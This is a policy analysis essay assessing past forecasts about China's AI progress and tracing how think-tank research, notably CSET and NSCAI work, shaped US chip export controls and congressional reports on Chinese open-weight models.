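In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, 2 June 2023), Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind. They concluded from this that fear of China was a poor reason for the United States to avoid regulating AI.

They had good evidence that Chinese models were weak. Baidu had launched its chatbot with prerecorded answers. The Beijing Academy's celebrated WuDao 2.0 looked enormous partly because it combined several models. Of the Chinese language models whose chips they could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and three used Chinese ones. Chinese researchers told them that China was at least two or three years behind.

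The first claim was too pessimistic. The largest gap Epoch finds since 2023 is 14 months, so "years" was probably an exaggeration even at the time, though Epoch had the benefit of hindsight. Less than 20 months after the article, DeepSeek released R1, which Raschka places 130 days behind the best proprietary model. A reader in Congress would reasonably have expected the gap to last longer than it did, although Toner, Xiao and Ding were, strictly speaking, describing the present and allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". American Affairs later described DeepSeek's release as a moment when China's abilities surprised America.

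Some of the article's reasoning held up. Chinese laboratories did remain dependent on American chips. The article compared them to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, and this was roughly right, since they stayed very close behind. Its predictions about the effects of censorship and regulation were less accurate. It warned that China's draft rules on generative AI could seriously obstruct developers, but the government softened those rules the following month.

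Their second claim has held up better. It relied partly on the size of the American lead, and that part of the argument has weakened as the lead has shrunk. A rule that delayed American companies by three months would use up an eighth of a two-year lead, but all of a three-month one. They also argued that Chinese developers faced stricter rules than American ones, and this remained true while the Chinese developers caught up. Regulation evidently did not prevent fast progress, although China helped its companies by relaxing the strictest proposals.

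Graylin also concluded in 2026 that sensible safety rules would not slow the United States down, although he started from the opposite premise, that the gap was only two or three months. Sam Altman had warned senators in May 2023 that regulation might let China make faster progress. Congress did not pass the kind of law he was discussing, and China still closed much of the gap. Avoiding such a law was therefore not enough to preserve the US lead, though this doesn't prove that the law would have been harmless.

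### The national AI law

On 10 July 2023 Sheehan wrote that China's existing rules were laying the groundwork for a comprehensive national AI law, which the country would "likely release in the years ahead". He thought the law could be as important as the European Union's AI Act, then still unfinished. He had good reason to expect a Chinese law, because the State Council had said a month earlier that it would prepare a draft.

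More than three years later there is still no law or official draft. The State Council dropped the law from its annual plan in 2025, and officials promised in 2026 to speed up work on it.

Sheehan's forecast of a law "in the years ahead" has not failed, because it sets no deadline. No such law had passed by the end of 2025, but one passed in 2028 would still make the forecast correct. Forecasts about the gap between Chinese and American models can be just as vague. In July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks". That sets a rough deadline, but even a small gain would count as narrowing the gap.

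Sheehan's paper contained other predictions that are easier to check. He expected China to keep issuing rules on particular uses of AI, and it did. He also cautiously suggested that the internet regulator, the CAC, might struggle to keep its leading role as regulation moved beyond online content, and that a government reorganisation might give the science ministry more influence. Instead, the CAC has kept its role and begun to address new dangers such as cyberattacks, while the science ministry has become mainly an adviser.

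The delay fits the theory that Chinese leaders relax control when they feel technologically weak, since ChatGPT had just given them a reason to put growth first. But the theory was proposed after the delay, and Singer and Sheehan themselves wrote in 2025 that Beijing's next moves had become "harder than ever" to anticipate.

### China's ability to spread technology

Ding (2023) put the diffusion school's view to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023, saying in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" if judged by its capacity to spread new technology through the economy.

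The figures on cloud computing still support Ding, since Chinese businesses use it at about half the American rate. Industrial robots are a strong counterexample. China installs them at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web, and Graylin puts its share of the world's installations at 54 per cent. Robots are concentrated in manufacturing, while almost every kind of business can use cloud computing, so Ding's description fits Chinese offices much better than Chinese factories. How widely businesses use AI itself would be a fairer test than either, but download counts for Chinese models don't measure that.

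### Who has changed their mind

Some analysts have updated their views in public. Allen warned from the start that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries might smuggle chips home and that the agency enforcing the controls lacked money and staff. After Huawei's phone appeared, he wrote a report on what it meant for the controls and discussed the policy's shortcomings with The Wire China. He was correcting a policy he supported, which is a smaller change of view than abandoning it. *Where the Chips Fall*, from his own think tank, was blunter and listed two "critical oversights" in the 2022 rules, including that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

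In 2026 Sheehan mapped the Chinese bureaucracy, replacing his earlier expectations about the ministries. Dario Amodei openly changed his mind about slowing AI development, though not about chip controls. Ding has changed his emphasis more than his position. In 2023 he and his co-authors reassured Americans that Chinese models were far behind. His 2026 reply to Anthropic relied mainly on how slowly countries adopt new technology, an argument that would still apply if Chinese and American models were equally good.

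## How research on China reaches Western policy

Think tanks often list their citations, briefings and committee appearances as evidence of influence. These show that officials had a chance to hear an idea, but not that they acted on it. Four questions help to decide whether research changed a policy:

- Did the idea appear in research before officials adopted it?
- Did its authors, or people who had read them, take part in the decision?
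- Does the policy follow the research closely, including in points that few other people were making?
- Would the government probably have done much the same anyway?

It is hardest to judge whether a government would have acted without the research. A report can precede a policy and closely resemble it simply because its author understood what officials already wanted. The cases here are American because the British, German, Dutch and EU records show commissioned studies and committee evidence but no changed AI policy.

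### Routes into government

The most direct route is for researchers to take government jobs, where they can apply their own research. Ben Buchanan wrote dozens of papers, including *Machine Learning for Policymakers*, before he entered the White House. By December 2024, when Gregory Allen interviewed him at CSIS, he was leading many of the Biden administration's AI initiatives.

Researchers outside government have to find the right readers. Helen Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET has always sought out the relevant policymakers, briefed them and worked with their teams on legislation. Much of the demand comes from specialists inside the agencies, who want details and evidence whatever politicians are saying in public. These officials also like research they can pass on, because internal government reports are often classified, whereas anyone can forward a link to a CSET paper.

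Toner gave one example of direct influence. A government agency told CSET that one of the centre's explainers had affected its choice between terms such as "generative AI" and "foundation model" for an important policy document. Toner didn't name the agency or the document, so outsiders cannot check the claim, but it is plausible because it is modest and the agency volunteered the information.

Researchers can put an argument on the public record by testifying, but lawmakers can ignore it. Hanna Dohmen (2025), a CSET analyst, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2025 that export controls alone could only delay China's progress. She wanted the United States to use the delay to speed up its own innovation. Less than three months earlier, the same commission had recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop AGI.

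Commissions also pass research on by gathering evidence for Congress and publishing long reports, which congressional staff can cite years later. In its April 2026 investigation of how China obtains American AI technology, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) cited the Review Commission's 2024 annual report and the 2021 report of Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI).

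The influence of translators is harder to trace. The committee's footnote for Xi Jinping's 2025 study session on AI cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, but gives the article an English title that begins with the same words as CSET's translation. The committee's staff may have read CSET's version and cited the original, or translated the title themselves. In the first case, a count of footnotes would miss CSET's contribution.

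Research also reaches Congress through the press. In October 2024 the firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei. A congressional committee cited Reuters for this discovery. Journalists therefore help decide which findings lawmakers notice.

Companies watch these reports too. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a report on chip smuggling in March 2025. He told The Wire China that within an hour of its publication, Nvidia had asked him for a meeting. The quick response suggests that Nvidia thought the report could hurt the company, but does not show that the report changed any official's decisions.

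### The people behind the October 2022 controls

The chip controls of October 2022 are the best evidence of the field's influence. Two detailed accounts of the controls' origins appeared in 2025. Noah Berman and Eliot Chen of The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, and WIRED published *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*.

The main idea, tighter control over chips and chipmaking equipment, appeared in research first. When Jason Matheny led CSET, Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-authored reports there urging the United States and its allies to adopt it. In 2021 the NSCAI recommended export controls to Congress. Chris McGuire, who led the NSCAI's research, told The Wire China that his colleagues had realised the semiconductor supply chain contained "a chokepoint".

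Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, Matheny and McGuire then took part in the decision. By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration, along with other former CSET staff, working on the National Security Council and in the White House science office. During the presidential transition, their superiors had told them to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. Buchanan later said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he and a small group had arrived with "convictions about the importance of computing power".

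The Commerce Department, which writes and enforces export rules, joined later. According to WIRED, Chhabra and Matheny told Alan Estevez, the department's new head of export controls, over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. Several former officials credited Chhabra's skill and persistence with getting the policy through the bureaucracy. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the group had used existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

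The controls went further than Khan's 2020 paper with Carrick Flynn, which had recommended restricting chipmaking tools while continuing to sell China finished chips for peaceful uses. By 2022 Khan was helping to design a policy that restricted both. The Wire China describes the limits on AI chips as an extension of a plan that began with chipmaking equipment. Those limits surprised even specialists such as Doug O'Laughlin of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who had not expected the United States to stop selling AI chips to China altogether.

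Jake Sullivan also went beyond the NSCAI's advice when he replaced its goal of a two-generation lead with the largest lead possible. The published papers therefore explain the policy's focus on chips and tools better than they explain how far it went. The authors probably had more influence by being in the White House than through any one document, because they could revise their proposals as they learned what the law and the president would allow.

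The official reasons for the chip controls also differed from the research. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that China's army used supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Sullivan later told the journalist Tina Nguyen that the controls concerned chips for training frontier AI models. According to a summary of *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, he also ran a classified exercise in the Situation Room in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might unfold, including the possible arrival of AGI. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 became a worry about China specifically. But Buchanan called the controls "long-overdue" whether or not AGI was near, so the case for them did not depend on belief in AGI.

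### Would the controls have come anyway?

The US government was restricting Chinese technology companies well before the CSET group took office. In 2019 Donald Trump's first administration required American companies to get a licence before selling to Huawei. The rule had little effect at first, because companies argued that goods shipped from factories abroad were not American exports. Allen called it "a humbling experience" for the administration.

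In 2020 Trump's officials responded with the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods made anywhere if American technology helped to produce them. They used it to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. They also put the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on a trade blacklist and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. McGuire credited the Trump administration with showing that the government had "the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

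Both parties also wanted a tougher policy towards China. Republicans in Congress welcomed the 2022 controls and demanded more. Biden told his staff to keep the chip controls narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition generally. Toner recalled that when she began working on the subject around 2017, American security officials were already preparing for a long rivalry with China, and AI was only a small part of it.

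Kot offers a deeper explanation. Since the 1990s the United States had tried to approve exports to Chinese civilians and refuse those that would directly help the army. This became harder as the Chinese state tied companies and military suppliers more closely together. American officials could no longer tell harmless buyers from dangerous ones, so they began restricting the whole country instead of particular users. Kot warns that the argument relies on a single case. The argument explains why a country-wide rule appealed to officials, and Allen's example of the banned Intel processors supports it, but it does not explain why they chose AI chips in 2022.

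Events in the summer of 2022 help explain the timing. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. China sent almost 200 aircraft into the island's air defence zone over the following week and fired missiles into the surrounding sea. Later that month American officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China.

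A former official said the Chinese exercises had made "steps that were well under way" more urgent. There is good evidence that the plan for the chip controls predated the exercises. Biden had approved it by early 2022. At a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan reportedly asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The United States used the foreign direct product rule against Russia in February 2022, eight months before the chip controls.

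The United States would probably have placed some new restrictions on Chinese chipmaking without CSET or the NSCAI, but it is much less likely that it would have banned exports of advanced AI chips to the whole country before ChatGPT was released. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the interviewer Sebastian Mallaby called the timing "quite some foresight". At the time, few people outside the AI laboratories believed that more computing power would keep producing better AI.

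Disagreements inside the administration support the same conclusion. According to *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble*, the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did. A year later Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly as good as the A800, but the White House and three other agencies rejected the idea. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, eventually called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". If her department had led the work, Nvidia would probably have kept more of its Chinese business.

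Most of this evidence comes from people who took part, and former officials may exaggerate their own importance. Allen, who called CSET and the NSCAI the two most influential institutions outside government on this policy, belongs to the same small community. But critics of the policy give much the same account, and the researchers' government posts are on record. On this evidence, researchers did a great deal to shape the 2022 controls, though they did not create the underlying rivalry.

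### Advice on American investment in China

Toner's other main example concerns outbound investment. In August 2023 Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury's detailed rules, which took effect in January 2025, ban some deals and require investors to tell the government about others.

According to Toner, CSET worked closely with the administration while it was considering these limits. Its researchers asked officials how they would put the limits into practice, what data they had and what data they would need. The data mattered because a government cannot enforce a limit on investments it does not know about. CSET could help answer these questions because it had the staff and maintains large datasets on Chinese technology companies.

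By this account, CSET advised on a policy that officials were already considering. Toner does not say that CSET proposed the limits, and she gives no example of a clause that changed because of its advice. No official has publicly confirmed the story, although several did for the chip controls. The case is therefore good evidence that CSET had access to officials, but weaker evidence that it influenced the policy. If CSET improved the rules, it probably made them easier to enforce without affecting whether Biden issued them.

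This kind of help is easy to underrate. Thea Kendler, who worked on the chip controls at the Commerce Department, told The Wire China that deciding where to draw the line was "a fraught process" and that officials had to keep revising the rules as they learned more. A researcher who spots an unworkable definition before a rule is published may do more good than one who writes a well-known essay about China's ambitions. But such work is rarely documented publicly, so a centre's own account may be the only evidence of it.

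### Losing the argument over Nvidia's H200

The Situation Room exercise of 2022 did not consider what would happen if a later president relaxed the controls. In August 2025 Trump reversed his own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 to China, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he announced that his administration would also license the H200, a much more powerful chip. Under the January 2026 rule, officials would review each H200 licence application instead of refusing by default. The rule also capped the number of chips and required independent tests in the United States.

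Many of the people who had built or defended the controls objected. Sullivan told The New York Times that the decision was "nuts". Chhabra and two CNAS analysts also opposed H200 sales. Allen drew on CSIS's research on chip controls in testimony to senators that December.

Analysts disagreed about strict controls. *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, published by Brookings, argued that they might achieve little while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The argument depended on the belief that AI progress had levelled off, which models released in 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, have since undermined.

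Supporters of export controls lost most of their readers in government during Trump's second term. In April 2025 Trump dismissed David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The administration later closed Feith's directorate, which had played a central part in designing the controls under Biden. In July the State Department closed its office for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department's export control bureau lost at least 30 per cent of its policy and licensing staff. A former official compared the result to designing a nuclear non-proliferation system "with no physicists".

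After leaving government, Feith continued to make his case from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He wrote that computing power was China's main weakness in AI and that American policy had drifted away from exploiting it. He could no longer put that argument in a memo to the president's staff and had to compete for attention with everyone else.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could speak to Trump directly. In August 2025 Trump called Nvidia's H20 chip "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded like the company's private talking points. By then, decisions on AI had become concentrated among a few people, especially Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI.

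Several of these decision-makers came from the technology industry. Transformer reported that Sacks was an investor in AI companies, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". An official who holds this view has less reason to accept an argument for chip controls that depends on AGI arriving within a few years.

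Trade also changed the purpose of the export controls. Biden's officials had insisted that the controls were meant to protect national security, not to gain an economic advantage. In May 2025 Trump's administration restricted exports of chip design software after China suspended exports of rare earths, then lifted the restrictions in July when Beijing resumed some sales. Research on how the Chinese army uses AI will have little influence on the controls if the president is mainly interested in what he can get in exchange for chips.

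Sacks argued that China should run its AI on American chips so that it would not build its own. His argument resembles Khan and Flynn's case for selling finished chips, but there is no evidence that he got the idea from their paper, and Khan now opposes such sales. Nvidia made a similar argument for its own reasons. A resemblance between a paper and a later policy is therefore weak evidence of influence unless someone can show how the idea reached policymakers.

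Critics may have had more success with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In August 2025 Trump suggested that he might allow sales to China of a version with 30 to 50 per cent less performance. Lennart Heim of RAND said that even a half-strength version would outperform the H100, and Khan said that unlimited sales would amount to cancelling the controls. In October the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, published a long assessment of the proposal. In November Trump said that the most advanced chips, including Blackwells, should not go to China. Given the timing, these analysts may have helped change his mind, but no official has said that they did.

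The same small circle has been deciding what to do about Chinese models. WIRED reported that the officials involved sat in several departments, disagreed with one another and did little to coordinate formally. A senior White House official described it as an argument "with ten sides". Whoever had the most influence with the president would probably settle it. To influence the decision, a think tank has to persuade a few individuals, and good relations with career staff at the Commerce Department may not help much.

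### What Congress reads

Congress has remained more receptive than the White House to supporters of chip controls. In its April 2026 report, the Select Committee asked lawmakers to pass bills on chip sales, chipmaking tools, smuggling and cloud access. Most of the report's 72 footnotes cite news reports, government documents, company statements, Chinese sources and the committee's earlier investigations.

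The table shows the main work by research organisations and specialist outlets that it cites.

| Source | What the committee used it for |
|---|---|
| NSCAI | A description of AI as several connected layers of technology |
| Institute for Progress | Estimates of how far China trails in making chips |
| MERICS | China's dependence on foreign chip design software |
| Jamestown Foundation | Chip design software, technology acquisition and military use of DeepSeek |
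| DSET, a Taiwanese research institute | Chinese use of data centres in Malaysia |
| ChinaTalk | The grey market for American models in China |

None of the committee's footnotes cites CSET, CNAS, CSIS, Brookings, Carnegie or RAND, though its staff could have heard their arguments in briefings or from former colleagues. The committee's call for country-wide limits on chipmaking tools is close to what Chhabra and CNAS recommend. Newer and smaller organisations supplied much of the specialist evidence, and a centre's budget would be a poor guide to how often this committee cites it.

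One of the committee's recommendations was that Congress make the Commerce Department require licences for cloud access to advanced AI chips. This became policy in some form on 16 November, when the department restricted Chinese customers' access to such chips in foreign data centres. Chhabra and Anthropic had also wanted such limits, and the public record does not show whose request was decisive.

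The committee also heard from people who disagreed with parts of its account. On 16 April it held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, described an illicit Chinese campaign to acquire American technology. Chan, of Brookings, argued at the same hearing that China puts adoption ahead of AGI, and called export controls "only partial solutions".

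Chan's testimony could not have changed the committee's report, which came out the same day, according to the committee's announcement, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). The committee concluded that without Western equipment, chips and stolen capabilities, China "could not field a competitive AI industry". Chan's evidence could still influence individual members, and anyone drafting a bill can use it. But an invitation to testify does not prove that lawmakers want to revise their views.

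Like Chan, Jeffrey Ding had put such views to Congress, testifying to senators about diffusion in 2023. The case for cooperation on safety has been heard less formally. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke at an event organised by Senator Bernie Sanders, not at a committee hearing. Congress has therefore heard all the main readings of China, but some more often and in more favourable conditions than others.

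### The report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and held private meetings with agencies, companies and academic researchers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's twelve recommendations, which include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

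The chairmen cite "public and government research" as evidence but identify only a September advisory from three American security agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, mentions evidence from the companies, the standards agency NIST, Forbes and unnamed independent researchers, but names none of the China research centres. Any citations of the centres' work must be less prominent than the evidence from companies and security agencies.

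Still, the report's main argument had appeared in research first. In March, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) described how cheap, open Chinese models attract users, whose use helps improve the models. The House committees opened their investigation in April. In June, CNAS (2026) warned that widespread use of Chinese AI would create dependence and give the Communist Party leverage. The chairmen made a very similar argument in November.

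The lawmakers may have borrowed this conclusion from a think tank, but they also had a simpler reason to be suspicious of cheap Chinese technology. Their foreword begins with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks despite an early warning from another House committee in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

Other specialists see the subject differently. In May, CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* described national security as only one dimension of a broader contest for influence over the world's AI. The committees call the release of open models a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance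 openness against control. In a July speech, Xi had praised open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable.

The chairmen's evidence partly supports Webster. They note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They present this as the stage at which China begins to exploit its customers' dependence, but it could equally reflect an argument among Chinese officials about security. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a plan to combine cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The quotation is good evidence that the idea exists in China but weaker evidence of government policy, because Chinese scholars often propose strategies that the leadership never adopts.

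The investigation's best evidence came from the companies. According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It said it could move most of this work to other models almost immediately, but that replacing a model built into a larger system might take up to six months. Few think tanks could have obtained these figures, because companies have little reason to give them to outsiders. The figures also weaken the comparison with Huawei, whose equipment took years to remove.
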